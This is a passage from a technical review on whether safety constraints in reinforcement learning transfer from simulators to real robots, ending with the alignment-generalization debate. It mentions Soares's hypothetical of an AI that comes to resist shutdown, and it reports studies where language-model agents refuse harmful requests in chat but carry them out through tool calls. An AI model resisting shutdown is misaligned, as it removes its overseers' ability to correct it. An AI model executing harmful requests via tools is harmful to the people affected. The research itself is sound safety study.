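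A common remedy for forgetting, *elastic weight consolidation*, penalizes changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. This can preserve safe behavior, but also behavior that is unsafe under the new dynamics. Coursey and colleagues found a similar conflict in experiments, where existing methods generally failed to stay safe and avoid forgetting at the same time. Their two safe versions of elastic weight consolidation reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

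Their setting is also easier in some respects, because the algorithm knows when each change occurs and the constraint applies to average cost, which allows individual violations. A real robot making 50 decisions per second would need about five and a half hours to take a million steps, and it could violate the constraint many times before it adapted.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Violations during adaptation | Data needed | Prior knowledge | Change tolerated |
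|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive shield | No conformal margin for the first 100 steps | 1,000 recorded episodes, then about 100 new steps | Hazard positions and form of the cost | New parameters each episode |
| Diabetes shield | Dangerous doses less likely but still possible | 15 simulated days per age group, then recent readings | Clinical limits | New patient |
| SCARED | Nearly all test episodes within budget | About 1 million training steps for the grid, then up to 50 episodes | Many related training tasks | New task that then stays fixed |
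| SafeMeta | Not reduced in tests with new speeds | 15,000 training rounds of 20 tasks, then a few updates | Many related training tasks | New task that then stays fixed |
| SBSRL | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | Several episodes on the real system | A safe starting policy and a bound on model error | None once learning starts |
| Continual learning, as in Coursey and colleagues | Allowed, if average cost is within budget | 1 to 2 million steps per change | Notice of each change | Abrupt changes between tasks |

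SBSRL offers the strongest protection during learning but assumes the most about the system. SCARED needs no bound on model error, but its safety in a new environment is supported only by test results.

All these methods struggle when the dynamics change quickly. SBSRL combines data from all earlier episodes, assuming that the dynamics stay the same. If the robot's motors wear out, the old data will make SBSRL's model assign low uncertainty to predictions that no longer fit the robot.

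The adaptive shield can respond faster, but it was tested with parameters that stay fixed within each episode. Suppose it fits its coefficients to the last 100 transitions, and the floor becomes slippery halfway through a run. Ten steps later, 90% of the data still come from the dry floor. Fitting only the last 20 transitions would cut that share to 50%, so the shield would detect the change sooner, but its estimate would be noisier the rest of the time. The conformal margin cannot compensate immediately either, because it widens only after the predictions start to fail.

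## What have real robots shown?

Hardware tests can reveal errors that no one thought to simulate. A researcher who lengthens a simulated leg knows exactly what has changed, but a real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, and nobody has a complete list of them. Hardware results so far are mixed. Policies trained with plain domain randomization went far over budget on a race car and a four-legged robot, but on another four-legged robot, a policy trained with domain randomization used less than a third of each budget that the researchers checked.

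### Where a simulator and a robot differ

The four-legged Solo-12, the robot in *CaT*, has small motors that should not apply more than 3 Nm of torque. Fifty times a second, its policy chooses a target angle $q^*$ for each joint. A much faster controller on the robot turns that target into a torque:

$$\tau=4\,(q^*-q)-0.2\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle in radians and $\dot q$ its speed. Suppose the target is 0.9 radians ahead and the joint is turning toward it at 4 radians per second. The torque is $3.6-0.8=2.8$ Nm, just within the limit. If the foot catches on the edge of a stair and the joint stops, the torque jumps to 3.6 Nm, although the policy's command has not changed. A simulator in which the foot clears that edge by a few millimeters would record no violation.

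Delay can have a similar effect. A joint turning at 10 radians per second moves 0.2 radians between policy steps, which changes the torque by 0.8 Nm. If a new target arrives one step late, the torque error can exceed a quarter of the torque limit.

Friction in the motors also absorbs part of the torque, so the leg falls further behind its target and the controller commands more torque. This friction changes as the motors wear, so a policy that meets its torque limit on a new robot may exceed it a year later.

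Finally, the robot has to estimate its own state. As and colleagues measured their race car's position with motion-capture cameras and estimated its speed with a low-pass filter, which smooths noise but lags behind sudden changes. If the filter has a time constant of 0.1 seconds and the car accelerates at 5 m/s², the estimate is 0.5 m/s too low. A car going 2 m/s then appears to be going 1.5 m/s, and its estimated kinetic energy is 56% of the true value. The cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy, so the error could affect the measured cost as well as the driving.

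Designers randomize as many of these differences as they can. Kim and colleagues varied sensor noise, motor friction, controller gains, ground friction, control delay, and the position and shape of the feet. Varying motor friction may cover some wear, but only if the range includes the friction of both old and new robots.

### A race car and a Unitree Go1

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, adds a penalty to the cost where randomized simulators disagree. They compared it with plain domain randomization, training every policy in simulation and running it unchanged on the real robot, with five trials per policy on a remote-controlled car and ten on a Unitree Go1.

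The car had to reach a goal among three obstacles. Collisions and leaving the arena incurred the same costs as in the simulated race-car task.

The Go1 had to follow commands of up to 0.45 m/s forward or backward and 0.2 m/s sideways, while turning at up to 1.3 radians per second. Each command lasted 1,000 control steps and was then roughly reversed. All policies received the same sequence of commands. The limit of 75% of each joint's permitted angle helps keep the legs from hitting each other, which can happen before any joint reaches its mechanical stop and may cause the robot to fall or damage itself.

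In simulation, both methods met the cost budget on both robots. On the real machines, plain randomization far exceeded it, while SPiDR stayed within it. The result on the Go1 was the same when As and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with PPO.

They plot the measured costs but don't give numbers for those costs or the hardware budgets, so the size of the overshoot is unclear. In a separate test on the car, they tightened the training budget to 7.5 and to 0, which implies that the actual budget was above 7.5. Tightening lowered the real cost but did not bring it within budget. With a training budget of 0, the algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint even during training. That test therefore shows how hard it is to train for a zero budget, but gives little evidence about whether a policy with that much slack would have transferred safely.

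SPiDR's safety came with little loss of performance. On the car, it earned more reward than the plain policies because they often drove too fast and overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot, and videos show no obvious loss of walking quality with SPiDR.

A third method, RAMU, did much worse on the Go1. It followed the commands in only 12% of trials (± 4.8 points) and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. But As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings and trained it in a single nominal simulator, as its official implementation does. They think it fell mainly because it was trained without domain randomization, and they suggest combining RAMU with it. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against RAMU's way of weighting bad outcomes.

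RAMU's falls also show how narrow the Go1's joint-angle constraint is. A robot lying on its side incurs no cost if its joint angles are within the limits, so an engineer who looked only at that cost could think the robot was safe.

### Twenty-five minutes outdoors

Kim and colleagues trained walking policies for seven simulated robots and deployed them on two real ones, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. The robots crossed slippery hills, stairs, loose planks and leaves that hid obstacles, without cameras or any other view of the ground. Raibo also climbed slopes of about 32 degrees at 1 m/s.

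The researchers checked more than whether the robots could walk. They recorded about 25 minutes of sensor data from Raibo on a hiking route and a campus route, then calculated three of the costs used in training:

| Constraint | Limit | Cost in simulation | Cost on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

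The torque cost doubled but stayed within its limit because it had started far below it. The other two costs fell, perhaps because the outdoor routes were easier than the simulated terrain.

Part of this slack comes from the training method. Kim and colleagues did not use a Lagrange multiplier. They added a *logarithmic barrier* for each constraint, which for a single constraint gives the objective

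$$J_p(\pi)+\frac{1}{t}\log\big(d-C_p(\pi)\big),$$

where $t$ is a fixed setting. Differentiating this shows that the barrier has the same effect as a multiplier of

$$\lambda=\frac{1}{t\,\big(d-C_p(\pi)\big)}.$$

This weight grows without limit as the slack approaches zero, so training settles at a cost below the budget. A smaller $t$ leaves more slack. In simulation, the joint-angle cost was 0.004 with $t=10$, 0.015 with $t=100$ and 0.023 with $t=1000$. P3O, a competing method that doesn't use the cost gradient once the constraint is met, finished exactly at the limit of 0.025.

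This may explain some of the difference from the Go1. For the Go1, As and colleagues used either Lagrangian training or CRPO, which improves reward whenever the estimated cost is within budget. Neither method encourages the policy to keep a margin below the budget. The robots, terrain, limits and randomized parameters also differed, so only a hardware comparison on the same robot with different values of $t$ could isolate the effect of the barrier.

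Kim and colleagues ran a *student* policy on Raibo that had learned to imitate a *teacher* trained with constraints. The teacher could observe the friction, the terrain and other facts available only in simulation, while the student had only a history of sensor readings. The student's training objective measures how well it copies the teacher's actions but contains no cost. The simulated costs in the table appear to belong to the teacher, so the change between columns reflects the copying as well as the move to hardware.

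Raibo's costs are also on a different scale from the Go1's. Each of Raibo's twelve joints adds one twelfth to the cost when it is out of range. A joint-angle cost of 0.007 therefore means that at least one joint was out of range between 0.7% and 8.4% of the time, depending on how often several joints were out together. Under the Go1's cost, any of those moments would be a full violation.

The outdoor data cover only three of the eleven constraints, the ones that Raibo's sensors can observe directly. The other eight include limits on foot slippage, body tilt, and ground contact by any part of the robot other than its feet. These may have held too, but the evidence that they did comes from simulation and from watching the robot walk.

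### Ending the reward when a constraint breaks

*CaT* also measured violations on a real robot, but trained without a cost budget. The name stands for "constraints as terminations". When a step breaks a constraint, training treats the episode as if it might have ended there, with probability

$$\delta=\max_i\;p_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{\text{excess}_i}{\text{largest recent excess}_i}\Big).$$

For the torque limit, $p_i$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Suppose a joint exceeds the 3 Nm limit by 0.5 Nm when the largest recent excess is 2 Nm. With $p_i=0.25$, $\delta$ is about 0.06, so the policy loses about 6% of its reward from that step onward. A larger excess removes more reward, so training pushes the policy toward smaller ones. When every violation ended the reward completely, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot is always breaking some constraint.

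The researchers ran the policies on a real Solo-12 over stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Each version had four training seeds, with ten attempts per seed at each of four obstacles, or 160 attempts in all:

| Version | Successful attempts | Time with any joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed tracking as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% |
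| Style constraints active on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first version had the lowest rate of torque-limit violations, partly because it often didn't start climbing the stairs when it had to go sideways. On that task, it succeeded in 42.5% of trials and exceeded the limit 0.3% of the time, while the second version succeeded in 85% of trials and exceeded the limit 1.8% of the time. The violation rate alone would not have shown whether the robot climbed within the limit or didn't climb at all.

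The third version had to keep its body level even on obstacles, which is impossible while climbing. It failed and exceeded the torque limit more often, so adding constraints did not make this robot safer in every respect.

In simulation, the first version exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a modified P3O. The rate on the real robot was also 0.5%, but the simulation test used flat ground and policies without terrain information, so the match does not show that the violation rate stayed the same after transfer. The hardware comparison did not include P3O.

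### Walking well is weaker evidence

A robot can follow its commands while repeatedly exceeding a joint limit, so a successful walk does not show that the robot met its constraints. In *Guided Constrained Policy Optimization*, an early example of constrained training for a real robot, Gangapurwala, Mitchell and Havoutis (2020) trained a controller for the four-legged ANYmal. According to Kim and colleagues, that method still handled several constraints as rewards and needed a separate generator of reference movements.

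In *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion*, Lee, Schroth and colleagues (2023) compared several constrained algorithms for practical use. According to *CaT*, they ran a modified P3O on a wheeled four-legged robot and made its policies safer. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) has almost the same abstract as the 2023 paper and compares five algorithms.

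According to As and colleagues, the evaluations by Lee and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues were largely qualitative, with constraint satisfaction assessed in simulation. They also say both groups used constraints mainly to shape the gait rather than to ensure safety. This description understates the value of Raibo's outdoor measurements. If it is right about Lee and colleagues, their comparison of algorithms is better evidence about which ones train well than about constraint violations on hardware.

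Besides falls and joint limits, constraints on humanoids can cover energy use during walking, as in *ECO* (2026). Energy is convenient for hardware tests because a robot can estimate it from its own motors, but a humanoid can stay within an energy budget and still fall.

### Adding a stage before deployment

All the transfers above went straight from simulator to robot. A designer can instead add an intermediate stage in which mistakes do little harm. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023), Hsu, Ren and colleagues fine-tune the policy in a more accurate simulator before deployment and combine this with shielding. For the race car, this might mean training first in the simple simulator without tire forces, then in a detailed one that includes them. As and colleagues credit the work with strong tests on real robots but object that the intermediate simulator requires a lot of computation.

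The method's full title also promises generalization guarantees. The simplest guarantee of that kind comes from testing a finished policy in $n$ new environments drawn at random. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true violation rate is at most

$$\text{observed rate}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the policy violates its constraint in 2% of 1,000 environments, the true rate is below about 5.9% with 95% confidence. If the policy also trained on those environments, the bound needs another term for how closely the policy has fitted them. In either case, the bound applies only to new environments from the same source, so a bound from simulated laboratories that all have dry floors does not apply to a building with wet ones.

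SafeAPT, which Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki introduced in 2022, uses the real robot for the intermediate stage. According to As and colleagues, it trains a collection of policies in simulation and chooses among them with *safe Bayesian optimization*. This technique predicts the cost of each untried policy, with a margin of error, from the measured costs of similar ones. The robot tries only policies whose cost should stay within budget even at the top of that margin.

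Suppose the budget is 25 and a cautious policy has a measured cost of 10. The model predicts that a slightly faster policy will cost 14, and at most 20, so the robot may try it. A much faster policy has a predicted cost of 18 but might cost as much as 30, so the robot can't try it yet. If the slightly faster policy turns out to cost 13, the upper estimate for the much faster one might fall to 24, and the robot could then try that too.

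This requires at least one safe policy to start from, and it requires similar policies to have similar costs. A cost that jumps at a threshold can violate the second condition, since a slightly faster car may start hitting an obstacle. The search for SPiDR's penalty weight also starts from a cautious policy, but it has no formal upper estimate of the cost before each trial.

### How far to trust the hardware results

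As and colleagues used only five training seeds for each setting. If one training run in five produced a policy that exceeded its budget on the robot, all five policies would still stay within budget about a third of the time. The 25 minutes of data from Raibo contain about 150,000 control decisions, but consecutive steps are so closely correlated that they amount to far fewer independent observations.

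The methods also received different amounts of tuning. On the real car, As and colleagues tried SPiDR with weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and highlighted 45 because it met the constraint and performed well. A carefully tuned alternative might have come closer to SPiDR's results.

Researchers tend to choose constraints that a robot can measure, so the evidence is strongest for joint angles and motors and much weaker for slips and collisions. Even a measurable cost can be wrong if it is calculated from the same faulty sensor readings that the policy acted on. An independent sensor could reveal the error.

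Laboratory equipment can make transfer easier than it would be in ordinary use. Motion-capture cameras supplied the race car's position. They also tracked the Solo-12, so that its policy could receive a map of the obstacles from a known model of the course. Neither test shows what would happen if the robot had to get the same information from its own cameras.

Parts of the robot other than the policy can also reduce violations. The low gains in the Solo-12's joint controller absorb impacts, and some motor drivers cap the torque automatically. If the cap is at or below the constraint's limit, the measured torque can never exceed that limit, even when the policy commands more. Researchers can separate the policy's effect from the equipment's by recording both the commanded and the delivered torque. None of these trials was designed to follow the same policy over months of wear.

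Failed transfers may also go unpublished. Suppose ten laboratories test a constrained policy on hardware and six find that it stays within budget. If all six publish but only one of the other four does, the published success rate is 86% (six of seven) instead of 60%. Researchers do publish failures of methods they are comparing with their own, such as those of plain randomization on the car and the Go1. But they have less reason to tune a competing method than their own, so those failures may overstate how badly it transfers.

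## Do constraints generalize less reliably than task competence?

On the real Go1, the policies that went far over their cost budget lost about as much reward as those that stayed within it. Results like this make constraints look more fragile than skills, and they may be, but checking whether the robot still works and is still within budget is a poor test of that.

### The same loss can be a success or a violation

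Suppose a policy has a return of 1,000 and a cost of 25, which is exactly its budget. On a new floor, both get 10% worse. A return of 900 still looks like success, but a cost of 27.5 is a violation. The constraint transferred as well as the skill, but the designer set a hard limit only on cost, and training left the cost right at that limit. If the job had required a return of at least 1,000, the policy would have failed that requirement too.

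Costs also tend to count threshold crossings, while rewards tend to vary smoothly. On a floor that added 0.05 m/s to its speed, the earlier runner gained 1.6% in reward while its cost almost quadrupled. If the task also had a threshold, with a step counted as a failure when the runner's speed was below about 3.08 m/s, the runner would fail on 10% of steps in training. A floor that slowed it by 0.05 m/s would raise that to 39%, the same increase as the cost showed on the faster floor, while violations of the speed limit would almost disappear.

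### Fairer measures

Comparing proportional changes, which are 10% for both reward and cost in the first example, tends to make constraints look fragile when the budget is low. The same change is a larger share of a smaller starting value. The simulation lemma gives the same bound for reward and cost if neither can exceed 1 per step. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a simulator that is wrong about one transition in a thousand, either discounted total can change by up to 9.9. That is about 10% of a perfect discounted return of 100, but 99% of the walker's budget of about 10.

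Percentage changes also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. When Kwon and colleagues moved their CPO policies to unseen patients, time in range fell by 12% and the risk index rose by 40%. But time outside the range rose by 83%, from 12.7% to 23.3%. The task therefore seems to generalize better than the constraint when measured by time in range, but worse when measured by time outside it.

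A reference policy helps with both problems. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) compares each safe algorithm with an unconstrained one and divides the percentage drop in cost by the percentage drop in reward. A stricter version uses a pessimistic estimate of each, so erratic algorithms score worse. The paper uses this ratio to rank algorithms, but a similar comparison could measure how much of what a policy learned survives a shift:

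| | Training environment | New environment | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, unconstrained policy | 125 | 150 | |
| Cost, constrained policy | 25 | 60 | |
| Cost avoided | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Return, random policy | 100 | 80 | |
| Return, constrained policy | 1,000 | 800 | |
| Return gained | 900 | 720 | 80% |

In this invented case, the cost is more than twice the budget of 25, yet the policy kept more of its learned ability to limit cost than of its learned ability to do the task. Much of the extra cost comes from the new environment being more dangerous for any policy.

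An engineer deciding whether to deploy a robot needs a pass or a fail, so another approach is to set a threshold for return and one for cost, then count the environments in which the policy meets each. Both thresholds should leave the same relative margin. For example, if the policy earns a return of 1000 in training and its cost budget is 25, the engineer could require a return of at least 900 and train the policy to a cost of 22.5, which leaves a 10% margin on each. If the return then falls by 10% and the cost rises by 10%, they reach 900 and 24.75, so both pass.

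Equal percentages don't give equal protection if one quantity varies more than the other. A designer could instead set each threshold so that 95% of training runs pass in the nominal environment, then compare the pass rates in other environments.

### Why constraints might be more fragile

Even with a fair measure, constraints can be expected to transfer worse, partly because violations are often rare and training has little data about them. If 2% of episodes contain a violation, a batch of 500 episodes has about ten, and chance alone makes the estimated violation rate uncertain by about 31%. If the return varies by 20% from one episode to the next, the same batch gives its average to within about 1%.

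A policy that satisfies its constraints during training also collects little data on recovering from near-violations. A drone that stays a meter from every wall practices flying toward its target at every step but gets almost no practice at recovering from 10 cm away. When a gust pushes it that close, both its policy and its cost critic have to extrapolate.

This argument is weaker for a policy that uses a large cost budget. A walker that exceeds its joint-speed limit for 100 steps in every episode generates plenty of data on violations. The shortage of data is worst when the budget is close to zero, which is usually when violations matter most.

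Another argument is that a model gets corrective feedback from the world when it is incompetent but not when it lacks restraint. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, describes a model that has wrongly learned that logarithms nearly always start with the digit 2. If the model uses such an answer to simulate a bridge, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and fix it. But if training meant to teach niceness also taught the model to make people dependent on it, no calculation would fail as a result, so nothing outside the model would push it to drop the habit.

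A frozen walking policy can't trace its own errors, but its observations can reveal some of them. A delivery robot that has not reached the door still observes its distance to the door and keeps moving. If it has no sensor on its side panels, it gets no sign that it scraped a parked car. This asymmetry between task and constraint feedback depends on the sensors. The biped Bolt observes its joint speeds directly, so its policy has the information to slow a joint that is turning too fast.

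### Soares's argument and the replies

The broadest version of the claim concerns AI *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects a "sharp left turn," in which some future system becomes highly competent in fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behavior does not carry over.

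Soares argues that training on many different tasks teaches a system the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making effective plans, because the same simple logic underlies those tasks. Training therefore tends to produce general competence from many starting points. He sees no comparable force pulling the system's goals toward what its designers want, so those goals can still vary. Competence may even undo earlier safety training. A system trained to let its operators shut it down might begin to resist, since being shut down would interfere with almost any goal.

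Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and it produced a general intelligence that can now reason about genes. But people did not make reproduction their overriding goal, and they invented condoms to avoid it. One objection is that selection acted on hunger, sexual desire and the wish for status, and these still motivate people.

Beren Millidge reaches the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than achieving it, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. He notes that the *reward models* that score a language model's answers are often small additions to a much larger network. He also argues that caution is simple under uncertainty, because a system can treat anything unfamiliar as bad but must explore to act effectively.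 Millidge accepts that a policy trained to maximize a judge's score might find and exploit the judge's mistakes.

Results from constrained control support only part of this. SPiDR's penalty for disagreement among simulators is a form of caution under uncertainty, and it kept real robots within their cost budgets. But good judgment does not ensure safe action, since the robot arm that Tabbara and colleagues tested still hit objects in almost half of its runs when its safety filter had the objects' exact positions.

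*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous or supervised the AI is, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Constrained training has a similar division between supervised and autonomous operation, since the Lagrange multiplier corrects the policy only during training.

Soares's argument does not directly predict that a walking robot will exceed a joint limit. The robot does not become generally intelligent when it leaves the simulator, and its designers wrote down the cost they wanted to limit. Whether such a robot stays within its limits after transfer is therefore only weak evidence for or against his view. He says he could change his mind if we had a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if certain gains in capability came without a sharp left turn. He does not count a language model's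 good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way.

### Why constraints might transfer better

A policy that fails at its task may satisfy its constraint because of that failure. The Solo-12, for example, kept its torque low partly by not starting to climb. If a shift is severe enough to stop the robot from moving, the constraint will appear to have transferred perfectly.

Researchers can detect this by dividing cost by progress. Suppose a robot travels 10 m with two collisions in training, then 2 m with one collision on a new floor. Its cost has halved, but its collisions per meter have risen from 0.2 to 0.5. This correction doesn't suit every constraint. If a robot sent to a patient's room stops safely in the corridor, the safe stop has value even though the robot didn't reach the room.

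Avoidance can also be simpler than the skill it restricts. A wheeled robot can keep its distance, slow down or stop on almost any floor, while carrying a tray across a new floor may take precise control. The braking rule used by Guo and colleagues kept robots safe as the team grew from 3 to 21 robots, although engineers supplied that rule. Stopping safely takes more skill for a drone or a robot balanced on one leg.

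*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) gives the policy a learned estimate of how many steps separate it from an unsafe state. This distance doesn't depend on the cost budget, so the estimate should remain useful when the budget changes. In a navigation task, the researchers froze the estimator and transferred it with the policy to several new cost limits. The policy significantly outperformed a CPO policy transferred without the estimator. However, the test changed the cost limit rather than the dynamics, and the policy kept learning after the transfer, so the result provides little evidence about how a frozen policy would behave on a new floor.

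The same physical error often hurts both task performance and constraint satisfaction. For example, a slippery floor makes a robot slower and more likely to fall. In such cases, it may be more useful to ask what varied in training than which of the two transfers worse. In CoinRun, training varied the obstacles but not the coin's position, and avoiding hazards transferred better than reaching the coin.

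### Studies that measured both

Kwon and colleagues note that research on generalization in reinforcement learning has mostly measured reward, so few studies allow a direct comparison. These are the closest:

| Study | Task under the shift | Constraint under the shift | Which fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mankowitz and colleagues, altered simulators | Return of 673 out of 1,000 | Average overshoot of 0.18 per step | Constraint by proportion, possibly the task per step |
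| Kwon and colleagues, unseen patients | Time in range down 10% to 14% | Risk index up 36% to 80% | Depends on the measure |
| Queeney and Benosman, altered simulators | Loss since training not reported | 49% of cases over budget | Unclear |
| As and colleagues, plain randomization on the Go1 | Reward loss similar to SPiDR's | Far over budget | Constraint, judged by its budget |
| Kim and colleagues, Raibo outdoors | Walked over difficult terrain | All three measured costs within limits | Neither clearly failed |

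Mankowitz and colleagues measured an overshoot larger than most of their budgets, which suggests that the constraint generalizes less reliably than task competence. But their ordinary policy may have lost as much as 0.33 of reward per step, more than its overshoot of 0.18. The true loss depends on the policy's return in training, and the rise in cost depends on how far its cost was below budget there.

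The diabetes study doesn't settle the question either. Its time in range correlates with the training reward, and its risk index with the training cost. For all seven working algorithms, time outside the safe range grew by a larger percentage than the risk index did. But when each change is divided by its standard deviation across training seeds, of which there were only three, time in range worsened more for five algorithms and the risk index for two. Both measures also describe the same glucose readings, so comparing them is a poor test of whether constraints generalize less reliably than task competence.

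Queeney and Benosman offer better evidence that task performance and constraint satisfaction can generalize differently. Randomizing the tested parameter during training gave the highest return, but training against adversarial actions kept more test cases within budget. This doesn't show which of the two degrades more under shift, because they report each return relative to standard safe training in the same test environment. Those relative figures leave out how much return standard training itself lost.

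The test range also affects how their results should be interpreted. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023), which uses the same experimental design, centers the range on the training value and trains the randomized policies on the middle half. A centered range can include changes that make the constraint easier to meet as well as changes that make it harder, so the overall share within budget could hide many failures on one side of the range.

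Liu and colleagues' maximum-reward perturbations show that a policy can remain competent at its task while violating a constraint. They don't show how often this happens by chance, because the perturbations are chosen to produce high reward, which in these tasks comes with high cost.

None of these studies gives the task and the constraint the same slack. Raibo's joint-torque cost doubled outdoors without reaching its limit, while a policy that starts exactly at its limit can exceed it after a tiny change. Unequal slack alone could explain much of why constraints appear fragile.

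### Language models that refuse in text but act anyway

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many of these models now also work as *agents*, which call tools such as search engines or payment systems. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested whether refusals carry over to tool use, using 2,304 prompts and five models. Models often refused a request in chat but carried it out when they could call a tool, at worst for 66% of the requests a model had refused. In four of the five models, an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker when the model chose an action. Restoring the signal reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the models, so its loss can't be the whole explanation.

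*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a similar pattern on three safety benchmarks in models that process images. One suggested cause is that the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Showing the model the original request and image again before its final answer partly restored its refusals.

Some safety training does transfer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful tool use fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points in three models, which each kept at least 94.9% of their harmless calls. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same training did not transfer cleanly to every model.

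These experiments match Soares's claim more closely than the robot studies do, since the models can still use tools competently when they fail to refuse. But developers also train models to use tools, while safety training usually teaches refusal in written answers. The experiments may therefore compare a skill the models practiced in the new setting with a restraint they practiced little there.

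A refusal rate also differs from a cost budget. Researchers label each request harmful or harmless and count how often the model complies, but training did not have to keep expected cumulative cost under a limit. The model also moves from writing text to taking actions, rather than from one set of dynamics to another. A fall in refusals shows that safe behavior did not carry over, but it cannot be converted into a budget overshoot or compared directly with a robot's overshoot.
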